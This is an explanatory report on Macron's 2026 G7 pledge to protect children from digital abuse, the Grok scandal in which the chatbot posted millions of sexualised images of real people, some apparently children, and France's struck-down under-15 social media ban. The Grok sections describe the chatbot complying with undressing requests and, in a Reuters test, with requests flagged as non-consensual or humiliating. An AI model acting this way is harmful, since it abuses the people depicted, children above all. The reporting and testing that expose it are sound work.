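# Macron's pledge to protect children from "digital abuse" during France's 2026 G7 presidency

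## What did Macron promise in Delhi, and what can a G7 presidency deliver?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each year one member chairs the group, sets its agenda and hosts its meetings. France is the chair in 2026. On 19 February 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told an international summit on artificial intelligence in New Delhi that protecting children from "AI and digital abuse" would be a priority that year. He spoke a few weeks after an international outcry over users producing sexualised images of real people, including children, with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The G7's digital ministers adopted common principles on the online safety of minors in Paris on 29 May, and the leaders issued a call on the same subject at their summit in Evian on 17 June.

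### The words of the pledge

Macron gave the speech at the opening ceremony of India's AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series previously hosted by Britain, South Korea and France. His audience included heads of government, ministers, ambassadors and company chiefs. *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, lists the leaders of Spain and Brazil among those present, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google.

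Macron said in Delhi that "one of our G7 priorities" would be "children's protection against AI and digital abuse". This wording appears in the fullest record of what he said, a machine-made transcript published as Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), and it matches Kapoor's quotation word for word. Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) quotes "AI and digital-related abuse" instead, which hardly changes the sense. The transcript has errors, such as "sharing racism taking" where Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026) quotes "sharing rather than taking", but the passage on children is much cleaner.

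Macron devoted about 190 of the speech's roughly 2,100 words to children. He spent most of the speech on India's digital payment and identity systems, French data centres and start-ups, and the argument that countries such as France and India can build their own AI without submitting to anyone's hegemony. In the passage on children, he listed a G7 priority, a general principle and a French domestic measure without distinguishing between them. The three differ considerably in weight, and some press coverage also blurred them.

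Child protection was one of several priorities for France's G7 presidency, and it was on the agenda before Macron spoke in Delhi. The presidency's main aim, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), was to reduce imbalances in the world economy. Officials had presented the digital programme on 3 February, sixteen days before the speech, in the French Ministry of the Economy's *Présidence française du G7 filières finances et numérique* (2026). Protecting minors online was one of its four aims, alongside safe AI, the spread of AI through the economy, and a resilient and sustainable digital sector. The programme's section on minors covered privacy and safety settings, the risk of addiction, age checks and parental controls, but not abuse by means of AI. In Delhi, Macron added a president's backing, a large audience and an explicit mention of AI.

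Macron's principle was that there is "no reason our children should be exposed online" to things that are "legally forbidden in the real world". Few people would object to this. Where the law already forbids something, as with sexual images of children, applying the principle means enforcing the law rather than creating a new offence. But the principle offers little guidance on harms with no obvious offline counterpart, such as a feed that a company has designed to keep a 13-year-old scrolling.

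Macron then said that France was "embarking on a process" to ban social networks for children under 15. He named Greece and Spain as partners and told the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, "I know, Mr. Prime Minister, you will join this club." He called the group a new coalition of the willing. India's position was more tentative. Its government had said that it was discussing age-based restrictions with social media companies, as China Daily (2026) noted in its version of the Bloomberg story. Modi did not take up the invitation in his own address that day.

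This "club" is separate from the G7. India, Greece and Spain are not G7 members, and Macron did not ask the G7 to adopt an age limit in the passage. Bloomberg's headline nevertheless presented social media curbs as the G7 priority, and Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media* (2026) described him as calling for "a global ban". Judging the G7's later work by whether it produced a ban for under-15s would hold France to a promise Macron did not make on the group's behalf.

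Macron proposed no treaty, law or other legal instrument, and set no deadline or measurable target. He named no company and proposed no penalties. He said platforms, governments and regulators "should be working together" and that France stood ready to take "all necessary actions", but he didn't list any. He closed the passage by insisting that protecting children was a matter of civilisation, not regulation. That was shrewd in front of an American delegation hostile to AI rules, but it made the commitment even vaguer.

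### Grok, Washington and the other speakers

Macron did not name Grok; journalists linked his pledge to the chatbot. The Guardian's report, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*, describes him as calling for tougher safeguards after "global outrage" over the use of Grok to make sexualised images of children. None of its quotes from him mention the chatbot. Kapoor likewise put a sentence about a European privacy investigation into Musk's platform X and the images from Grok directly before the pledge, as context. Their reading is reasonable, since the scandal was recent and "AI abuse" describes it well.

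Macron pointed to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had spoken just before him. "No child should be a test subject for unregulated AI," Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Macron referred back to this with "You just mentioned it", and NDTV's *AI Must Not Replace Human Potential, But Augment It* also connected the two remarks. Guterres asked for guardrails that keep humans accountable, common safety measures, and a UN dialogue on AI governance that was to open in Geneva in July, but he proposed no measure specific to children.

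Modi's remarks on children were brief too. In the official English text, PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he compared AI to a school syllabus, which adults choose with care, and said it must be "child-safe and family-guided". He was more concrete about fabricated content, calling for watermarks and authenticity labels similar to nutrition labels on food. Such labels help viewers who might be deceived, but they do much less for a child shown in a sexualised fake, who suffers from the image even if viewers know it is false.

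The sharper disagreement at the summit was between Europe and the United States, over regulation in general. The day before Macron spoke, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser, singled out the EU's AI Act for criticism and, according to the Guardian, told delegates he would continue to "rant" against legislation that did not suit entrepreneurs. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and is applying it in phases, as B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026) explains. Without naming Krishnan, Macron replied that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation", contrary to what "some misinformed friends" had been saying. He described Europe as a place for innovation and investment that was also safe, and said "safe spaces win in the long run". The exchange matters for the pledge because the United States is a G7 member and France would need its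 agreement.

### What "digital abuse" can cover

Macron did not define "digital abuse", and the phrase can cover several harms that laws and policies treat separately. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child, including material made with AI. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of a person of any age, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or recording of a real person, and it need not be sexual. A nudification tool is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image. Using such a tool on a photograph of a child produces an image that is both a deepfake and CSAM.

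The problem extends beyond one chatbot. The Irish Examiner cites research by Unicef and Interpol in 11 countries, from the month of the speech, in which at least 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries this was one child in 25. The same article mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a 16-year-old who took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Macron's words do not make clear whether his pledge against "AI abuse" covers how chatbots talk with children.

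Two more terms describe remedies. Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to checking an identity document. Safety by design means building protections into a service before its release instead of after harm has occurred. A G7 text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives protective default settings and parental controls as examples.

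The right remedy depends on the harm. Age assurance can keep a 12-year-old off a social network or a pornography site, but it can't protect a 12-year-old whose photograph an adult feeds into a nudification tool, because the child is not the user. Either the company behind the tool has to prevent such images, or the authorities have to act against the people who make them. France's plan for under-15s therefore only partly addresses the harms behind the outcry over Grok, although Macron's listeners could easily have taken it as the answer.

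### How the G7 works

France had a prominent position in 2026 but little formal power. The G7 has no legal existence of its own and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry, and no treaty binds its members, according to Business Today's *What is the G7 and why does it still matter In 2026?* (2026). It grew out of a meeting of six leaders at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, after the first oil crisis; Canada joined a year later. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the European Union at G7 summits, but the EU does not count as one of the seven and never takes the chair (Malay Mail, 2026). But the EU has binding rules for online platforms and AI that apply in three G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy.

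The country holding the G7 presidency pays for the year's work, organises the meetings and sets the political direction, according to a description from the Élysée, the French president's office, reproduced by Climate Diplomacy. It can also invite non-members, and France asked Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland to join part of the digital ministers' meeting.

Most of the work happens well before the leaders meet. Each leader sends a personal representative, called a sherpa, to negotiate. The sherpas first met under the French presidency at Versailles on 20–23 January, according to the G7 Research Group's *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). France also ran seven separate ministerial tracks in 2026, for foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital matters, the environment and home affairs, with nearly 60 working groups under them.

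Child protection went to the G7's digital track, whose timetable appears in the French Ministry of the Economy's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026). Officials held their first working meeting online on 24–25 February, five days after Macron's speech. They met again in Paris in March, April and late May, with shorter online sessions in between. Ministers were then to discuss the protection of minors for 70 minutes on the afternoon of 29 May and adopt their declaration in the next ten minutes. On a schedule like this, officials do the bargaining and settle nearly all of the wording before ministers meet.

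All the members have to agree on the text. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which follows the G7's work, says hosts have traditionally been expected to "facilitate consensus among participating states". The chair chooses the subject and can write the first draft, but it cannot overrule the other members. A single reluctant government can weaken a sentence or have it removed, and the others must then decide whether to accept the milder text or issue a stronger one without that government.

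In 2026 the US government was the most likely to object. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, led the US delegation in Delhi, where his remarks included "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The French ministry also listed him as the US participant in the Paris meeting in May. A government that rejects global governance of AI can still sign a statement about children, since few politicians want to appear obstructive on that subject. But anything resembling an international regulator, or common binding rules for AI companies, was out of reach from the start. French ambitions for the summit as a whole were also modest. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) describes one of Macron's two apparent goals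 as a constructive dialogue between President Trump and the other members on "a limited number of issues".

G7 texts are political commitments that no court can enforce, but some have led to lasting institutions. The French Foreign Ministry credits the group with the creation of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The results on AI have been weaker. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, members adopted a mechanism to recognise companies that successfully apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In the successful cases, governments followed the communiqué with money, staff or a standing body whose work others could check.

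The French programme of 3 February gives a fair idea of what officials in Paris thought the G7 could do for children. They wanted principles defining a safe digital environment for minors, an action plan for G7 countries to cooperate on them, and perhaps a scientific platform to assess the risks minors face online. They did not propose a common law, a shared age limit or penalties for companies. A joint text with some follow-up would therefore count as a success for the programme, but it would be at best a start towards the goal Macron described in Delhi of making the internet "a safe space", because only parliaments, the EU and national regulators can force a company to change its product.

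France also had limited time, because the United States takes over the presidency in January 2027 and will set that year's agenda. No G7 rule requires a new chair to continue its predecessor's work.

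## How did Grok come to produce sexualised images of children, and how many?

Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok and owns the social network X. In the last days of 2025, huge numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people in the photographs were women, but some were children. The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. Researchers extrapolated that figure from 101 such images they found in a sample of 20,000.

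### How the images spread on X

Grok has a public account on X as well as a private chat window. When users ask the account for a picture in a post, it publishes the result as a reply that anyone can see, whereas a stand-alone chatbot shows the picture only to the person who requested it. xAI had also been permissive about sexual content before the scandal. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics.

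AI Forensics reports that requests on X to undress people grew through December. X then made pictures much easier to alter by adding a one-click editing feature, described in Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch to 29 December. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

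*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large analysis of the episode, collected 50,000 posts from between 25 December and 1 January that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly all written by someone other than the original author. These shares cover all requests, including plain questions, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

Most of the troubling pictures of minors that Bouchaud describes began when a teenager, usually a girl, posted a photograph of herself, sometimes with a harmless request. Other users, apparently men, then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok carried out every one that Bouchaud lists. The sample also contained pictures of children who looked younger than five. Because the teenagers used X themselves, an effective age limit might have kept some of their photographs off the site.

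A fairly small group seems to have been behind much of the abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, which draws on data from 7 January, attributes a substantial share to prolific posters. It also reports complete or partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts, so at least some of the people involved could be traced.

On 31 December Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, estimated that about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute was appearing in the stream it watched, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Later estimates were far higher. Around 31 December, Grok's account also posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The account publishes whatever the chatbot generates, so the apology is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. By 6 January governments around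 the world were protesting, as the Associated Press reported in Chan (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

The company first responded by blaming its users. On 3 January Musk wrote that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. TechSpot reported that an X spokesperson repeated this to the press and added that the company removes illegal material, suspends accounts and works with the police. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement had reached the highest level in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

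AI Forensics argues that users were not solely to blame. Simple, direct requests were enough, so users didn't have to defeat any safeguard, and the organisation concludes that the company could have foreseen the misuse. Comparison with other companies supports this. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it generates anything, that Google's image tool Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content, and that both have been "far less visibly abused at scale". Abuse of those tools may be less visible because they do not post their output to a social network, but Reuters found the same difference in January when its reporters gave identical requests to each system, in a test described below.

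### What the company changed, and what testers found

X announced its first restriction on the night of 8–9 January, so sources give either date. Grok's public account would now create images only for paying subscribers. Volume fell considerably, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of the images rose from 22% before the change to virtually all afterwards. But subscribers could still make sexualised images, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* remarks that X had merely turned the problem into a premium feature. Users who did not pay could still alter pictures through X's own editing button and through Grok's separate website and app.

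The second restriction came on 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators in several countries had opened investigations. X's safety team said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for both paying and non-paying users. X would also block new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The statement covered Grok on X but not Grok's website or app, and for new images, a person's protection depended on the law where the user was.

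The measures only partly worked on X itself. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports the next day that the block was not yet working. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in its first sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. The paywall alone could have reduced the number of images without changing their content, so the drop in the share suggests that xAI had also started filtering. Paying users may have wanted different images, but that would hardly explain so large a fall. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

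Much less changed outside X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to show minors, and the organisation passed those cases to French regulators and a French body that handles reports of child abuse material. On 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images. Engadget reported that Apple and Google continued to offer the app, although their rules forbid such software and they had removed similar apps from smaller developers.

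*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) reports the most systematic test. After X announced its curbs, nine reporters gave Grok photographs and asked it to alter them, telling it that the people shown did not consent. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the picture would humiliate them. Five days later, it produced such images for 29 of 43 requests (67%). Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same requests.

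Journalists designed these scenarios to be abusive, so the percentages do not measure how much of Grok's everyday output was abusive. The fall from 82% to 67% is also too small, on so few requests, to be clear evidence of improvement. The test concerned consent rather than age, so it does not measure how Grok treated photographs of children. It does show that the changes of 14 January had not reached the chatbot behind the public account. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* likewise reports that the flood of images on the public X account had stopped by then, while the chatbot went on complying.

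A reporter for The Verge found another gap by testing Grok on pictures of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, where he did not need an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. In March xAI also limited its image generator on the website and the app to subscribers, but sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still appearing on Grok in June.

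### Where "tens of thousands" comes from

Press reports have often put the number of sexualised images of children at "tens of thousands". This figure almost certainly comes from a single estimate published on 22 January 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool sorted the sample into sexualised and other images, and reviewers checked by hand the sexualised images in which someone appeared to be under 18. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 of people who were probably children.

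If the sample of 20,000 images represents about 4.62 million (the unrounded total that the CCDH's results imply), each image in it represents about 231 on X. Multiplying the sample's 12,995 sexualised images by 231 gives roughly 3 million, and multiplying the 101 of children gives about 23,300. The CCDH's published totals are 3,002,712 and 23,338. Over eleven days, 23,338 images is an average of one every 41 seconds, a figure that was also widely repeated, though use rose steeply during that period.

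The figure of 23,338 is approximate, because a different random sample would have contained a different number of sexualised images of children. For images this rare, the count typically varies by about its square root, which here is ten. Doubling that gives a 95% range of about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 on X. "Tens of thousands" is therefore a fair description of the upper part of the range but slightly overstates the lower end. The sampling error for the 3 million figure is about 30,000 either way.

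Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to calculate but probably not the largest. The CCDH's AI tool had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). This score combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the tool flags. An error of a few per cent on 3 million images is more than 30,000 images. For the images of children, manual checking guards against false alarms but does much less about images the tool missed, which would make the estimate too low.

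The reviewers did not know the ages of the people depicted. They judged from appearance, which cannot establish whether someone is 17 or 19. AI images are even harder to judge because the software may have made a body look older or younger than the real person's. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the 23,000 images "appear to depict children", but many retellings leave out the word "appear".

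The figure of 23,000 also depends on the definition of "sexualised". The CCDH's definition, which Engadget quotes in full, covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Some of the CCDH's examples are disturbing, such as a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had altered to put her in a bikini. But a picture of a child in an ordinary swimsuit could also qualify, so the figure is not an estimate of how many images a court would treat as child sexual abuse material. The total does, however, exclude cartoon images, which the CCDH counted separately at about 9,900.

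The CCDH also did not look at the users' requests, so it cannot say how many of the 23,000 images were altered photographs of real children and how many showed children who do not exist. It does not give a number of victims either, since several images may show the same child and one image may show several children, as in one of its examples, which shows six girls.

Its finding about removal depends less on these judgments. On 15 January, a week after the period ended, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Even when a post was gone, the image remained available to anyone with its direct address. X had declared "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" that week.

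X and xAI did not respond when The New York Times asked them about the estimates. The closest thing to a rebuttal was Musk's statement, eight days before the CCDH published, that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the number was "literally zero". Even if true, this would not contradict the CCDH, because its definition does not require nudity. Musk's statement is also hard to reconcile with what AI Forensics was finding on Grok's website, where explicit material was common and some of the people shown looked underage.

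Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The CCDH campaigns on the subjects it studies, so its definitions deserve a close look, but other researchers' counts make it unlikely that it invented the scale of the problem.

### How the other counts compare

Conger and colleagues, working separately from the CCDH, obtained their image totals from an analytics company. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. Their total of 4.4 million images in nine days is consistent with the CCDH's 4.6 million in eleven days. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to judge age and clothing, and confirmed the clothing results by checking 100 images manually.

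| Count | Images examined | Period | Share sexualised or in minimal clothing | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | 65%, people of any age or sex | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | at least 41%, women only | no estimate |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | 53%, people of any age or sex | 2% appear 18 or younger; 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing |

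The independent researcher Genevieve Oh calculated a higher share, finding that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. The estimates therefore range from 41% to 85%, partly because The Times deliberately estimated low and left out men. The researchers also looked at different days and defined "sexualised" differently. They agree that a very large part of what Grok posted in those weeks was sexual, and that the total ran into the millions.

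There is less evidence about images of children. Only the CCDH estimated a total, and the best check on it is Bouchaud's sample, which was the same size. His 2% figure has caused some confusion because it includes everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, and 18-year-olds are adults. The comparable figure is his 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, which is less than a third of the CCDH's rate. Scaling it up as the CCDH did would give a total of about 7,000.

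The 7,000 figure isn't a better estimate. Most of Bouchaud's period fell before the surge, he doesn't present his collection as representative, and he judged images only by clothing, while the CCDH also considered poses and situations. The gap shows how much the count depends on dates and definitions. It seems safe to say that Grok posted thousands of sexualised images of apparent children on X within two weeks, and quite likely more than 20,000. None of these counts includes pictures people made privately in the app or on the website, where the material was more explicit.

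### Grok and the wider problem

Fake sexual images existed long before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok made such images easier to create and gave them an enormous audience. Data from the forum and Grok don't show how many children have appeared in such images, and the best evidence on that comes from asking children.

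The figure of 1.2 million children who reported sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves comes from household surveys by Disrupting Harm, a research project of the UN children's agency UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT International and Interpol. In each of 11 countries, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers from a nationally representative sample of households, according to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). The researchers then multiplied the share of children who reported such deepfakes in each country by the number of internet users that age, and added up the results.

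Large countries dominate a total like this. Tables in UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a September report from the same project, imply that Brazil has about 16 million internet-using children of this age and Montenegro about 47,000. A rise of one percentage point in Brazil adds more than 160,000 children to the total, compared with fewer than 500 in Montenegro. Each Brazilian child in the survey represents some 16,000 others, so a few answers there can noticeably change the total.

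The highest rate, one child in 25, is 40 children in a sample of 1,000. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 5%. The range is somewhat wider in practice because household surveys usually interview people in clusters.

The September report gives a slightly different figure, over 1.1 million children in nine countries: Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. It also quotes the statement the children responded to, "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me." They chose from five answers ranging from "never" to "very often", and the researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

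Such answers can undercount or overcount AI fakes. Children can report only the fakes they know about, and shame may keep them from mentioning those. UNICEF Innocenti warns that differences between countries may reflect children's willingness to talk as much as the abuse itself. Children also can't easily tell whether someone used AI or ordinary photo editing. One young woman from Montenegro told the researchers that someone had put her head on another person's body, which was possible long before image generators existed.

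The survey does not measure what Grok did, because interviewers in the nine countries worked in 2024 and 2025 and captured almost nothing of a surge that began on the last day of 2025. X is not among the five social networks where children most often reported sexual abuse of any kind, which were Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, in that order. The project also covered no G7 country, so it offers no direct estimate for the children whose governments were about to negotiate in Paris and Evian.

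*Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (Global Issues, 2026), citing the research institute Childlight, reports that official cases of technology-facilitated child abuse in the United States rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024, with a significant share involving deepfakes. Growth that fast probably reflects better detection and reporting as well as more abuse. Case counts also miss most abuse. Across the 21 countries that Disrupting Harm has surveyed since 2020, children reported fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and more than four in ten told nobody.

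The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, applies the strictest test. Its staff assess every report, web address, image and video against the threshold for criminal content, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Many of the swimwear pictures in the CCDH's sample would probably fall below that threshold. But Indicator reported in January that the IWF had also found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The CCDH's estimate excludes that imagery because it covers only what Grok posted on X.

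These figures cannot be meaningfully added together. The CCDH estimates images, UNICEF estimates children, Childlight reports cases, and the IWF counts items that meet a criminal standard. They also cover different periods and countries, and the same event can appear in more than one of them or in none. A girl in Mexico who found a fake picture of herself in 2024 could be among UNICEF's 1.2 million even if nobody reported it to the police or a hotline. The schoolgirl whose selfie a stranger altered on X is among the CCDH's 101, whether or not she learned of it.

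## What is France's ban on social media for under-15s, and has it taken effect?

France's law banning children under 15 from social networks has never taken effect. Parliament passed it on 21 July 2026, five months after Macron's speech in Delhi. The Constitutional Council struck it down on 14 August, eighteen days before it was due to start. The government sent a milder draft to the European Commission on 14 September. In early December that draft was still not law, and the Commission had proposed EU-wide rules that could delay or replace it.

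### What Parliament passed

Laure Miller, a member of the National Assembly, tabled the bill on 18 November 2025, according to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the French state on draft laws. The Assembly passed the bill on 26 January, so it was already halfway through Parliament when Macron said in Delhi that France was "embarking on a process".

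The Assembly favoured a general ban, whereas the Senate's version of 30 March divided social networks into two groups. A minister, after consulting the media regulator Arcom, would list the networks whose content or recommendation systems could harm children's development, and under-15s would be banned from those. They could use other networks with permission from their parents, who could set limits on content, hours and total time. The European Commission's *Právní předpisy zaměřené na ochranu nezletilých před riziky* (2026), the Czech version of a notice that France sent to Brussels in April, describes both versions.

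Miller and the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly presented a compromise on 20 July in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026), the report of a joint committee of the two houses. The compromise dropped the Senate's two groups. Both houses approved it the next day, by 243 votes to 2 in the Senate and 279 to 81 in the Assembly, according to *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans* (Loupia, 2026).

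The Assemblée nationale's *Texte adopté n° 339* (2026) forbade under-15s access to any "online social networking service" provided by an online platform. French law defines such a service broadly, as one where users can connect and communicate with each other, share content and discover other users. The ban would have covered TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, according to CBS News' *France's social media ban for children under 15 struck down*. It exempted online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and platforms for sharing open-source software or educational projects. Munch (2026) therefore slightly overstates the ban's scope in *France bans under 15 from accessing social media* by writing that the compromise left no platform exempt.

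The ban was to apply to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and would have extended to children's existing accounts from 1 January 2027.

The final text forbade access but did not specify who had to check users' ages or how. It set no penalty for platforms, parents or children, and gave no authority the job of enforcing the ban. Earlier versions were more specific. Under the Senate's version, Arcom would have supervised networks based in France or outside the EU, after consulting the French data protection authority about age checks. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the Assembly's January text referred breaches by platforms based elsewhere in the EU to the authorities that enforce the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU is probably the reason the final text omitted such details.

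### Why EU law limits what France can do

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets the duties of online platforms across the EU, including duties to protect minors. It applies directly in every member state so that platforms face one set of rules instead of 27. Member states therefore cannot add their own duties on matters the Act already covers.

The Act also gives the Commission the lead in supervising very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The country where a platform has its EU base handles most other cases, and many of the networks popular with French teenagers are based in Ireland. Even a detailed French law with heavy fines would therefore have left French regulators with little direct power over the companies that matter most.

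France can still decide at what age its residents may use social media. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said in January that French authorities "have the right to establish a digital age for their citizens", according to an AFP report in New Vision. He added that the Commission would enforce the limit against very large platforms if the French law complied with EU law. About a week later, after Spain announced a ban for under-16s, he called additional national obligations on platforms "a clear no-go", as quoted in Euronews' *Brussels cautions EU countries against overstepping with social media crackdowns* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a state may choose the age, but only the EU may impose the resulting obligations on large platforms.

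Before adopting rules for online services, EU governments must send the draft to the European Commission and wait, normally for three months, while the Commission examines it. France notified the Senate's version on 9 April, so the waiting period was due to end on 10 July, or on 10 August if the Commission formally objected.

The Commission objected in an opinion seen by Brandstätter (2026, *EU opinion on French social-media law separates age rules, platform obligations*). It indicated that France could regulate access to social media but could not create separate national duties on age verification or parental consent. The Senate's version relied on parental consent for every network that the minister had not listed. According to Munch, the French government had also warned senators that parts of their text might breach EU law.

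Removing those parts did not settle the matter. On 29 July, eight days after the final vote, *EU-Kommission bremst Macron* (Meineck, 2026) reported the Commission's position that individual member states could not currently require platforms such as TikTok to check ages. Without such a requirement, the ban would depend on children giving their real date of birth, or on the Commission being willing to act under the DSA.

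Meanwhile, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was preparing an EU-wide response. In March she asked two special advisers, Jörg Fegert and Maria Melchior, to chair a panel on child safety online and possible age restrictions. The panel met three times before they delivered their report on 13 July. Fegert and Melchior (2026) take what they call a developmental approach, in which protections change as a child grows up.

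The European Commission's Special Panel recommends that the EU restrict access to social media and other risky services for children under 13, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Younger children could have limited access only with a parent's authorisation and supervision, or for education. The panel also wants age checks that preserve privacy, protective default settings, and limits on features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. Munch (2026), in *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*, adds that the panel would place the burden of proof on providers and leave room for further national limits above 13. The panel therefore supports an age limit two years lower than Macron's, as one measure among several.

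### Why the Constitutional Council struck it down

The French Constitutional Council reviews laws before they take effect if at least 60 deputies or senators ask it to. Two groups of deputies did so in July, one from the radical-left party La France Insoumise and one from the Socialist Party (PS), according to the government's written defence of the law (French government, 2026). In their challenge, the Socialists said they fully shared the law's aims and cited reports on the harm done by endless feeds, unlimited screen time and poor moderation, but they objected to a blanket ban as the remedy (PS, 2026).

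In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the Conseil constitutionnel started from the freedom of expression in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which in its view now includes access to online communication services for minors as well as adults. Parliament may restrict this freedom only by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate to the aim. The Council accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud was a good enough reason to limit access, but it rejected Parliament's method for three reasons.

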